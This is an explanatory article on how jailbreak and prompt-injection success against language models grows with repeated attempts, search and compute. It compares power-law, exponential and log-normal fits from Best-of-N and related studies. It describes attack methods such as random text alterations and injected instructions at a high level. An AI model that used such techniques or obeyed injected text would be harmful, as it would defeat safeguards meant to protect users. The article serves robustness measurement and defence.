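# How attack success on language models grows with attempts, examples, search and compute

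## What is counted, and what the candidate curves look like

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as one for instructions on making a toxic gas. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. Prompt injection is a related attack in which the attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads for someone else, such as a web page or an email. Many models now work as agents, which run commands, read the results and choose what to do next. A person can misuse an agent by giving it a harmful job with many steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far agents get with such jobs on simulated networks. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

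An attacker who fails once can usually try again, and because models choose their words partly at random, the same request can be refused once and answered the next time. The security firm Gray Swan tested this on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong prompt injection worked 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Predicting the success rate at 10,000 attempts requires knowing the shape of the curve, which researchers disagree about. Some fit a power law, and others argue that its exponent drifts or that failures fall exponentially. Studies of agents usually find that success grows with the logarithm of the budget.

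### Four budgets

The simplest budget is the number of independent attempts, N. The attacker sends many versions of a request without using the earlier responses. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent up to 10,000 versions of each request, varied with random capitals and scrambled letters.

An attacker can also lengthen a single prompt by filling it with shots, which are example dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) were unsure whether the added examples make these attacks succeed or whether models that accept very long prompts are easier to attack.

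Their own experiments mostly concern search steps. In one of their attacks, each step tries small changes to a string at the end of the prompt and keeps the best one, for up to 128 steps. Each step builds on the earlier ones, so the steps are not independent attempts.

For agents, the budget is the number of turns (rounds of acting and reading the result) or of tokens (words or pieces of words). For its paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and the security company Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A token total depends on which tokens are counted. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts everything the agent reads and writes, including its private reasoning, but excludes the tokens of any model that grades the answers. The same total can be used for one long run or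 split among several short ones, which are again independent attempts.

Some researchers measure attacker effort in computing operations. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, put four kinds of attack on one such axis. If every step uses the same amount of compute, the conversion only shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic axis. But an agent that rereads a growing transcript uses more tokens with each turn, so the curve over tokens can have a different shape from the curve over turns.

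### What counts as success

Researchers usually report the attack success rate at N attempts, or ASR@N, which *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines formally. In each attempt, the attacker writes a prompt, the target model responds, and a grader (a person or another model) marks the response 1 if the attack succeeded or 0 if it failed. ASR@N is the chance that at least one of N attempts is marked 1, averaged over a set of harmful requests. The failure rate, 1 − ASR@N, is the average chance that all N attempts are marked 0.

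A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts (N) and the grading method. When Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a trained attack generator with one attempt but better with 15. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating the same requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the grader checked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model judged the answers.

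### One request and its hazard

Take a single request and let p be its single-attempt probability, the chance that one attempt on it succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 0.01, this gives 1% at one attempt, 9.6% at 10, 63% at 100 and nearly 100% at 1,000. The chance that every attempt has failed halves about every 69 attempts.

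The hazard is the chance that the next attempt succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed. For this request it is always p, because past failures have no effect on the next attempt. Each attempt therefore multiplies the failure rate by 1 − p, so the failure rate decays exponentially. More generally, the failure rate after N attempts is the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_N), where hᵢ is the hazard at attempt i. If the hazard shrinks in proportion to 1/N, this product falls roughly as a power law.

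Hazards come from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies them to an agent's failures rather than an attacker's successes. The hazard is then the chance that the agent goes wrong in the next stretch of a task, with length measured by how long a human would need. If that hazard is constant, the agent has a half-life, a task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

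Averages over many requests usually depart from the single-request formula. If every injection in Gray Swan's test had a 4.7% chance of success against Opus 4.5, attacks would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% of the time within 100. The measured rate is fairly close at ten attempts (33.6%) but far lower at 100 (63%). Newer models also fall below the formula. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeed 3.1% of the time on one attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15, while the formula gives about 38% for 15 attempts. For Anthropic's Opus 5, the rate rises from 0.2% to 2.0%, while the formula gives about 3%.

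One likely reason is that requests differ. Suppose half the requests have p = 0.02 and the other half never succeed. The average at one attempt is still 1%, but at 100 attempts it is 43%, and it never passes 50%. The average hazard also falls, from 1% at the start to 0.23% after 100 failures, because the easier requests have dropped out, although no request has become harder. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found in jailbreak data that failures on each individual request fell exponentially, while the average over requests followed a power law for most models.

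The average hazard could also fall because each request gets harder as the attack goes on, and a single average curve can't show which explanation is right. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a version of this for agents, where the hazard is again one of failure. The same curve of success against task length can come from tasks with constant hazards and unequal difficulty, from hazards that fall during a task, or even from hazards that rise. Zhao's remedy, which requires some assumptions, is to run each task several times and count how often two runs both succeed. For a search attack, the equivalent would be to run several separate searches on each request.

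### The candidate curves

In the table below, N stands for any of the four budgets, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to data.

| Curve | Formula | Axes that make it straight |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay of failures | 1 − ASR = C·e^(−μN) | log of the failure rate against N |
| Power law | 1 − ASR = c·N^(−a) | log of the failure rate against log N |
| Log-linear growth | ASR = s + g·log N | success rate against log N |
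| Logistic (S-shaped) | ASR = 1 / (1 + (M/N)^b) | log of the odds of success against log N |
| Step-like | ASR near 0 below N = M, high soon after | none |
| Exponential with a plateau at A | ASR = A·(1 − e^(−μN)) | log of (A − ASR) against N |

If the failure rate decays exponentially, success rises quickly and then levels off as it approaches 100%. On a logarithmic budget axis, the curve is S-shaped and easy to confuse with a logistic. For a single request with a small chance p of success per attempt, going from 10% to 99% success takes about 45 times the budget.

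A power law has a much longer tail. With an exponent of 0.3, each tenfold increase in budget halves the failure rate, however low it already is. Two of the rival accounts modify this curve. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) multiplies the power law by an exponential when the attack is strong relative to the model's safety training. On log-log axes, the resulting curve starts nearly straight and then bends sharply downward. In *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), the exponent rises slowly with N, so the line bends more gently.

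Log-linear growth adds the same number of percentage points at every doubling. AISI found roughly this pattern for agents' tokens. It gives the example of a model that might score 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that pace the model would reach 100% after 13 more doublings, at around 400 billion tokens, so the curve has to flatten by then.

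The logistic curve avoids this problem because it levels off at both ends. Howe and colleagues plotted some of their results on search attacks on axes that would make a logistic curve a straight line. The curve is close to log-linear in the middle, and near the top the failure rate follows a power law, so data from only one part of it can be mistaken for a log-linear curve or a power law.

Step-like curves make most sense for a single task that needs a minimum amount of work. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model with a budget below 30 million tokens finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Averaging over many tasks with different minimum budgets produces a smooth rise instead of steps.

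Any of these curves can have a plateau. Wang and colleagues fitted an exponential approach to a ceiling, and the other formulas can get one if success is multiplied by a constant below 1. On a log-log plot of failures, a plateau appears as a line that flattens. A plateau can reflect how the test was run or graded rather than a limit of the attack. Hughes and colleagues traced apparent plateaus for two models to human graders overturning some of the automatic grader's verdicts, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that turn caps and timeouts can produce plateaus in tests of agents. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the last measurement is a lower bound on what the attack can achieve.

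### Why a short range fits several curves

Suppose that an attack succeeds on 20% of requests at 10 attempts and on 60% at 100. Four of the curves can pass exactly through both points:

| Curve | N = 10 | N = 32 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 20% | 44% | 60% | 80% |
| Log-linear | 20% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Logistic | 20% | 38% | 60% | 90% |
| Exponential decay | 20% | 32% | 60% | over 99.9% |

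A measurement at 32 attempts could probably rule out exponential decay, but the other three predictions lie within six percentage points of each other. With the 159 requests that Hughes and colleagues used, the standard error can be as large as four points. At 1,000 attempts, the power law predicts that a fifth of the requests remain unbroken, the logistic curve predicts a tenth, and the log-linear curve predicts none.

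A slowly drifting exponent is even harder to spot, because the line hardly bends over a factor of ten in N. Larger budgets help, but only if the set of requests is also large. In a small set, nearly all the remaining failures eventually come from the single hardest request, and the average failure rate then falls exponentially because that request's failure rate does. Biroli thinks this could explain the exponential falls that others have reported.

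### Two formulas called a power law

The term "power law" covers two formulas in this literature. Hughes and colleagues fitted −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), while Feng and colleagues derived 1 − ASR = cN^(−a). The letter a is a multiplier in the first and the exponent in the second. Both formulas give straight lines on logarithmic axes, but the vertical axis shows −log(ASR) for the first and 1 − ASR for the second.

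Feng and colleagues point out that −log(ASR) is nearly equal to the failure rate, 1 − ASR, when ASR is close to 1. With natural logarithms, a success rate of 95% gives 0.051 for −log(ASR) and 0.050 for the failure rate. At 50% the values are 0.69 and 0.50, and at 1% they are 4.6 and 0.99. An attack that improves from 1% to 10% cuts −log(ASR) in half but lowers the failure rate only from 99% to 90%.

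The choice between plotting −log(ASR) and plotting the failure rate changes the reported exponent. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hughes and colleagues reached 41% success at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. A power law through those two points has an exponent of about 0.28 if it is fitted to −log(ASR), and about 0.21 if it is fitted to the failure rate. Exponents from the two formulas are therefore comparable only where success is close to 100%. The formulas also differ at small budgets. The one that Hughes and colleagues fitted always gives a success rate between 0 and 1, but cN^(−a) can exceed 1, which would mean a negative success rate. Feng and colleagues derive cN^(−a) for large N and give a correction for small N.

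## The case for a power law in the number of attempts

When an attacker sends thousands of randomly altered versions of each request, the success rate lies close to a straight line on suitable logarithmic axes, which suggests a power law. This pattern holds for many models and for text, images and speech. Averaging over requests would produce the same line if each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt and enough requests have a very small chance. This derivation doesn't depend on anything specific to language models or safety training, and it also predicts when the line should not appear.

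### The Best-of-N experiments

Hughes and colleagues took their 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. For each one, a program sent new random variations to the target model until a response counted as a success or the program reached the limit of 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and speech. For images, the program wrote the request into a picture and varied the font, colours and position. For speech, it varied the speed, pitch and background noise of a recording. GPT-4o graded the responses, and people then checked every apparent success.

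| Model | Text, 10,000 attempts | Images, 7,200 attempts | Speech, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | takes no speech |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

A single unaltered request worked 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the Claude and GPT models, 53% to 71% of the successful text attacks needed no more than 100 attempts, and the rest were spread over the remaining 9,900. On the Gemini models, most of the successes came after the first 100 attempts.

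The team fitted −log(ASR) = aN^(−b) to each curve, leaving out the first five data points. The fit was good for many models and all three kinds of input, though on GPT-4o success rose slightly faster than the fitted line at large budgets. Lines fitted to the first 1,000 text attempts predicted success at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

In this formula, a sets the height of the line and b its slope. Hughes and colleagues found that the slope was similar for many models while the height varied a lot. Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the text data and published the constants. The last two columns below are calculated from these constants.

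| Model | a | b | Success at one attempt, according to the line | Increase in attempts that halves −log(ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.63 | 0.45 | 7.2% | 5 times |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.44 | 0.31 | 3.2% | 9 times |
| GPT-4o | 3.64 | 0.40 | 2.6% | 6 times |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.64 | 0.49 | 2.6% | 4 times |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.16 | 0.30 | 0.2% | 10 times |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.30 | 0.26 | 0.2% | 15 times |

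The slopes differ by nearly a factor of two. That is small next to the factor of about 40 between the starting points, but it matters at large budgets. Halving −log(ASR) takes four times as many attempts against GPT-4o mini and 15 times as many against Gemini 1.5 Pro. These data therefore support a common shape better than a common exponent.

### Why altered prompts beat plain repetition

Hughes and colleagues also sent each request unaltered 500 times. On the three text models they compared, altered prompts succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as plain repetition. The curves for altered prompts were also steeper on logarithmic axes, so the gap widened with more attempts.

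Most of the useful randomness seems to come from the prompts. The researchers repeated the text attack at temperature 0, where the model nearly always picks its most likely next word. Success fell by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also took altered prompts that had worked and sent each one 100 more times at the normal temperature. The text prompts worked again about 30% of the time. A new variation would work much less often on a request that had taken hundreds of attempts to break, so some variations are much better than others. Even so, most of the successful prompts were far from reliable.

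The simple formula for a single request assumes the same chance p of success at every attempt. It still holds despite these differences between prompts, as long as the attacker draws each variation afresh and ignores earlier results. The chance that the next attempt succeeds is then an average over all the variations the program might produce, and this average is the same at attempt 1 and attempt 5,000. The value of p depends on the request, the way of altering it, the model and the grader.

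### How exponential decay can average to a power law

In the jailbreak data, the average across requests follows a power law for most models, even though failures on each request fall exponentially with more attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, using 128 problems and the Pythia family of small open models. Nobody had trained those models to refuse the problems, so the power law doesn't require an attacker or a defence.

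Averaging over requests changes the curve. Suppose half the requests have a success probability per attempt of p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.001. After 100 attempts, almost every easy request has been broken, while about 90% of the hard ones remain, and the average hazard among unbroken requests has dropped from 5% to 0.1%.

The table below compares this set with two others that have nearly the same success rate on the first attempt. In one, every request has p = 0.0505. In the other, a "ladder", half the requests have p = 0.1, a quarter have p = 0.01, an eighth have p = 0.001, and so on without end.

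| Failure rate after N attempts | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests equal | 95% | 60% | 0.6% | near 0 | near 0 |
| Two groups | 95% | 67% | 45% | 18% | 0.002% |
| Ladder | 95% | 65% | 33% | 16% | 8% |

With two groups, the failure rate falls quickly, slows down, and then falls quickly again once attacks begin to succeed on the hard group. The ladder has no final group, so harder requests always remain to slow the decline. From 10 attempts onward, its failure rate halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.30, even though the failure rate for each individual request decays exponentially.

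### The condition for a power law

The ladder is a special case of a general result that Schaeffer and colleagues proved. Let f(p) be the density of single-attempt probabilities, so that the area under f between two values of p is the share of requests between them. The average failure rate is then

1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp, taken from p = 0 to p = 1.

When N is large and p is small, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN). This is near 1 if p is far below 1/N and near 0 if p is far above it. So, roughly, N attempts succeed on requests with p above 1/N and fail on the rest.

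Suppose that near zero the density is f(p) = C·p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. The share of requests below the threshold is the area under this curve from 0 to 1/N, which is (C/b)·N^(−b). The failure rate should therefore be roughly proportional to N^(−b), a power law with exponent b.

The sharp threshold is an approximation, because N attempts can all fail on a request whose per-attempt success probability is just above 1/N, and one can succeed on a request just below it. The exact result for large N is C·Γ(b)·N^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. For any b between 0 and 1, this is at most 12% below the threshold estimate and has the same exponent. At large N, the same power law holds for −log(ASR), which Hughes and colleagues plotted.

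The value of b depends on how common the hard requests are. If b = 1, the density is flat near p = 0, and ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many failures. If b is below 1, as in all the jailbreak fits above, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero. With b = 0.3, each tenfold band of p contains half as many requests as the band above it, as on the ladder.

A second theorem shows the converse, that if the failure rate follows a power law with exponent b at all large N, the density must behave like p^(b−1) near zero. The proof needs mild conditions, such as no group of requests with p exactly equal to zero. The power law and this kind of hard tail are therefore equivalent if attempts are independent and p is constant. Many distributions have such a tail, and the distribution of the easier requests affects only the early part of the curve.

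The condition also rules out some distributions. If every request has a p of at least 0.001, the average failure rate must eventually fall exponentially, however much the requests differ above that level. A lasting power law therefore needs requests with p arbitrarily close to zero, and these requests have to become rarer at the right rate as p approaches zero.

### The model that departed from the law

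One model in the Best-of-N data, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow a power law. Its −log(ASR) fell faster than a straight line on logarithmic axes. Schaeffer and colleagues use the same theory to explain this: the attack could succeed on every request within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the overall decline. On each request, failures fell exponentially, as they did for the other models.

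This is good evidence for the averaging account, because the same calculation explains both the power law and the exception. Someone who knew only the spread of p for each model could have predicted that Llama would be the exception. The exception also shows that repeated attacks don't always produce a power law, because a strong enough attack on a weak enough model can remove the hard tail.

### A formula from the Beta distribution

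The theorems describe large N and leave the rest of the curve open. Feng and colleagues get a formula for every N by assuming that the single-attempt probabilities follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with density

f(p) = p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β).

The constant B(α, β) makes the total area equal to 1. Near p = 0, the factor (1 − p)^(β−1) is close to 1, so the density is roughly proportional to p^(α−1). The theorem requires this form, so the exponent of the power law is α.

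To find the average failure rate, multiply the density by (1 − p)^N and integrate. The multiplication only changes the power of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the integral is another Beta constant:

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

This can also be written as a product with one factor for each attempt:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

Each factor is 1 minus the hazard at that attempt, so the hazard after n failures is α/(α + β + n). At large n the hazard shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which produces a power law. It shrinks because each failure is further evidence that the request was hard from the start.

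For large N, the product approaches

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α)

The failure rate falls faster when the exponent α is larger. The paper reverses this in a remark about the budget needed to reach a target success rate, but the formulas are clear. The other parameter, β, mostly moves the curve sideways. The multiplier in front of N^(−α) is close to β^α unless β is small, so the failure rate is roughly (N/β)^(−α), and doubling β has about the same effect as halving the number of attempts.

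For example, with α = 0.4 and β = 4, the values Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the multiplier is Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) = 10.14/6 = 1.69.

- At 100 attempts, the failure rate is 1.69 × 0.158 = 0.27, so the attack succeeds on about 73% of requests.
- At 1,000 attempts, it is 1.69 × 0.063 = 0.11, which means about 89% success.
- At 10,000 attempts, it is 1.69 × 0.025 = 0.04, which means about 96% success.

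Each tenfold increase in attempts removes 60% of the remaining failures. Reaching 95% success takes about 6,600 attempts, and reaching 99% takes about 370,000. The hazard falls from 9% at the first attempt to 0.4% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000.

The large-N formula is inaccurate when there are few attempts. At ten attempts it gives 33% success, while the exact product gives 41%. At one attempt it gives a negative success rate, while the exact answer is α/(α + β), or 9%. The paper's correction replaces N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which in this example is N + 3.7. The corrected formula agrees with the exact product to within a tenth of a percentage point, even at one attempt.

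The team tested the assumption on 12 combinations of three kinds of attack, two target models and two graders. They sampled 10,000 attempts per request for each combination. A Beta distribution passed their statistical checks in nine combinations, was marginal in one and failed in two. For the three problem cases, the team cites borderline test results or an excess of requests on which attacks almost always or almost never succeeded. With only 159 requests, a pass means the data don't clearly contradict the Beta distribution, and other distributions might pass too.

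The fitted α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44, much more widely than the slopes for random alterations in the earlier study. The highest value came from ADV-LLM, a trained attack generator, used against Llama 3.1 8B. Its developers had trained it on a closely related Llama model, and it succeeded on every request within 1,000 attempts, according to one grader. The same generator had an α of only about 0.16 against GPT-4.1-mini. The exponent therefore depends on the attack, model, grader and set of requests, and applying a value from one combination to another is risky.

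### Why a weaker attack can overtake a stronger one

Because attacks differ in α, the one that does best on a single attempt can fall behind later. The fitted values that Feng and colleagues report explain why random alterations overtook ADV-LLM within 15 attempts against GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM has α = 0.16 and β = 0.44, while random alterations have α = 0.37 and β = 2.14. Putting these into the exact Beta formula gives the following success rates:

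| Attempts | ADV-LLM | Random alterations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% |
| 10 | 49% | 50% |
| 100 | 65% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 90% |

The measured rates at 1,000 attempts were 75% and 93%, so two numbers per attack describe most of the curve.

Both of ADV-LLM's parameters are below 1, so the density peaks near p = 0 and near p = 1. This means the attack almost always works on some requests and almost never on others. ADV-LLM's fit implies that about 26% of requests have a p below one in a thousand, compared with about 11% for random alterations. A high average success rate at one attempt can come from easy requests, which further attempts can't improve much, while the rate at large N depends on the hard ones.

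A third attack, Jailbreak-R1, uses a reasoning model to rewrite requests. Its fitted values put it behind ADV-LLM at one attempt and ahead from the third attempt onward. ADV-LLM would have ranked first of the three in a test with one attempt and last in a test with 1,000.

Rankings of target models can change for the same reason. In the Best-of-N fits above, Claude 3 Opus starts as the easiest model to break, at 7.2%, while GPT-4o mini starts at 2.6% but has a steeper slope. Their fitted lines cross at about 1,600 attempts, after which GPT-4o mini is the easier target. The order of two models at a small budget is therefore weak evidence about their order at a large one, unless their slopes are known to be similar.

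### Where the hard tail comes from

The theorems explain why the average follows a power law if the requests have the right spread of difficulty, but not why the requests have that spread.

The requests themselves seem to be part of the answer. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took and compared the rankings between models. The rank correlations were typically between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so requests that are hard to get past one developer's model tend to be hard to get past the others. The correlations were lower, at 0.3 to 0.5, for a model protected by circuit breakers, a defence that interferes with the model's internal processing of harmful content. The number of attempts a given request took still varied a lot between models.

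This supports the idea that difficulty is a stable property rather than an accident of one test run. It also means the exponent depends partly on who chose the requests. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders aim for a range of difficulty, without too many very easy or very hard items, and that this could create the tail. They also suspect a selection effect, in which researchers are more likely to pursue and publish a neat power law than an untidy curve.

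The original experiment, the analysis that explained it and the tests of the Beta formula all used 159 requests from HarmBench, so the evidence is narrower than the number of papers suggests. They show that a power law describes many attacks and models on that set. A set with more requests of medium difficulty, or more requests on which no attack can succeed, could give a different exponent or no power law.

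Researchers also can't observe the part of the distribution that matters most, where p is closest to zero. After 10,000 attempts, a request with p = 0.00001 will still be unbroken about 90% of the time, and it then looks the same as a request with p = 0. Researchers can count how many requests fall below the limit of measurement, but they have to assume how those requests are spread between the limit and zero. Over the measured range, a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve, can look much like a Beta distribution even though it has no fixed exponent.

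Hughes and colleagues write that the trend suggests their attack may eventually break any request. That conclusion depends on the same assumption. Under a Beta distribution no request has p = 0, so success always approaches 100%. Feng and colleagues also give a version in which a share π of the requests can never be broken:

ASR@N = (1 − π)·(1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α))

Here success levels off at 1 − π. If π is small, the curve looks like an ordinary power law until the failure rate gets close to π.

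### Newer models

The models in the original experiment date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times. Hughes and colleagues reported in the paper's 2025 conference version that the attack also works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. The tests on GPT-4.1-mini provide full curves for a 2025 model. Much less public data exists for the leading models of 2026. VentureBeat compared safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that only Anthropic reported how prompt injection success grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score.

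Anthropic's figures fit the general idea that targets differ in difficulty. According to VentureBeat, when Claude Opus 4.6 was operating a graphical interface without added safeguards, a prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If every attempt had the same 17.8% chance, success would have passed 98% after 20 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts, which puts an upper limit on its success rate but doesn't show the shape of the curve.

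The Decoder gives three figures for Opus 4.5, which allow a slightly better test: 4.7% at 1 attempt, 33.6% at 10 and 63% at 100. On the −log(ASR) axes, the slope is 0.45 over the first tenfold increase and 0.37 over the second, similar to the slopes from 2024. A straight line through the first and last points predicts 30.5% at ten attempts, about three percentage points too low.

The plain Beta formula does worse. With α and β chosen to match the first two figures, it predicts about 85% at 100 attempts, compared with the measured 63%. A much simpler assumption works better than either formula, namely that 63% of the test cases each have a 7.5% chance of success per attempt and the other 37% never succeed. It predicts rates of 4.7%, 34.0% and 63.0%. Under this assumption, the failure rate decays exponentially to a plateau of 37% and doesn't follow a power law.

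Three points are too few to show whether success follows the straight line or levels off, and prompt injection is a different task from the one in HarmBench. But at 1,000 attempts, the straight line would give a success rate of about 84%, compared with 63% for the plateau.

As models become harder to attack, testing the power law requires more attempts. In Gray Swan's prompt injection test, success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Schneier on Security gives figures of 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 43.9% for Luna, the weakest version of GPT-5.6. Each figure is a single point on a curve whose slope is unknown. When 98% of attacks still fail at the largest number of attempts, almost any curve will fit, and the data don't cover the hard tail on which the power law depends.

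## The case that there is no fixed exponent

The failure rate follows a lasting power law only if requests become rarer slowly as their chance of success approaches zero. Biroli argues that they become rarer too quickly, so the failure rate falls more and more steeply as attempts accumulate, and no single exponent describes it. The argument starts from a model of a single attempt, which Biroli adapted from the physics of glasses, where a particle sits in a trap until random thermal motion carries it over the edge.

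### Two barriers per attempt

In the barrier model, every attempt has to get past two barriers. The first depends on the request and stays the same however the attacker alters the prompt. The second depends on the alteration, so each new random alteration brings a new barrier, usually low but occasionally very high. The chance of success falls exponentially with the combined height of the two barriers, by a factor of about 2.7 per unit.

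Five numbers then describe how a language model holds up against one kind of alteration:

- the average height of the baseline barrier across requests
- how much the baseline barrier varies between requests
- how susceptible requests are to alterations on average, meaning how low the added barriers tend to be
- how much this susceptibility varies between requests
- the correlation between the two, which is positive if requests with high baseline barriers also tend to be more susceptible

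In symbols, one attempt succeeds with probability

e^(−α − η/T), capped at 1,

where α is the baseline barrier, η is the added barrier and T is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. For a given request, η follows an exponential distribution with an average height of 1/β, so a large β means a susceptible request. Across requests, α and log β both follow bell curves.

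The temperature divides only η. Biroli pictures the baseline barrier as a narrow gap, which is equally hard to find at any temperature, and the added barrier as a hill, which is easier to cross when the motion is more random.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has an average α of 1.81 and a typical β of 0.41. At temperature 1, an alteration with an added barrier of 1 succeeds on a typical request about 6% of the time, and one with an added barrier of 4 succeeds 0.3% of the time. Averaging over all possible alterations gives the single-attempt probability of the request:

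p = e^(−α)·βT/(1 + βT)

For these values, p is 4.7%.

### Why the exponent drifts

Taking the logarithm of p gives a single effective barrier for each request:

E = −log p = α + log(1 + 1/(βT))

The first term follows a bell curve by assumption. When the added barriers are high, the second term is close to −log(βT), which also follows a bell curve. When they are low, the second term is too small to matter much. E therefore roughly follows a bell curve, so p is roughly log-normal.

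A power law requires the number of requests to fall by the same factor with every extra unit of E, as it does in the hard tail of Schaeffer and colleagues' theorem. Under a bell curve, that factor keeps growing. The table below shows this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using Biroli's fitted mean (4.40) and standard deviation (1.76) for E.

| Single-attempt probability p | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| above 0.1 | 12% |
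| 0.01 to 0.1 | 43% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 38% |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 7% |
| 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.3% |
| below 0.00001 | 0.003% |

The band from 0.0001 to 0.001 holds one-fifth as many requests as the band above it. The next band down holds only about one twenty-fourth as many as that. On the earlier ladder, each band held half as many as the one above it.

The local exponent is the steepness of the failure curve at a given budget, on logarithmic axes. The threshold at p = 1/N becomes E = log N, so the failure rate is roughly the share of requests with E above log N, and the local exponent measures how fast this share shrinks as log N grows. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the local exponent at large N approaches

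(log N − μ)/σ²

The exponent grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts, N, and never approaches a fixed value. Each tenfold increase in attempts eventually adds about 2.3/σ² to it, where σ measures how much requests differ, so the exponent grows more slowly when requests differ more. Biroli's fuller formula gradually approaches the same limiting behavior.

The failure rate under a log-normal falls faster than any power law, but not exponentially. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a paper on training models by reinforcement learning, proves that if the density of p vanishes as fast as e^(−c/p^a) near zero, with c and a positive, the failure rate falls at least as fast as an exponential of some power of N. The log-normal lies between that case and the power law.

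Whether E should follow a bell curve depends on what makes a request hard. Bell curves typically arise when many small influences add up. *DecompRL* (2026), a paper on code generation, shows that a Gumbel distribution of −log p would produce the formula Hughes and colleagues fitted, −log(ASR) = aN^(−b). A Gumbel distribution arises when the largest of several separate obstacles determines how hard a problem is. Its upper tail is exponential, so it gives a fixed exponent. Biroli assumes the bell curve and then tests it.

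### Measuring the exponent

Biroli attacked five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The requests came from AdvBench, another public collection of harmful requests. Two Qwen models received 400 requests each, and the other three received 100 each. For the main measurements on the two Qwen models, Biroli drew 100 alterations of each request and sampled 300 responses to each alteration. A separate run used 10,000 alterations with one response each.

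Most of the alterations added random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. This requires access to the model's internals. A smaller test with scrambled letters and random capitals, as in the Best-of-N experiments, gave different constants but the same bell-shaped distributions.

On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the local exponent rose from about 0.1 at two alterations to above 2 between 100 and 1,000, with no sign of levelling off. The low starting value is consistent with a power law, because the failure rate can't fall steeply under any smooth curve while most requests are still unbroken. The two accounts differ on whether the exponent eventually settles. In the earlier Beta example with α = 0.4 and β = 4, it also starts low, at about 0.14 for two attempts, reaches 0.38 at 100 and then settles at 0.40.

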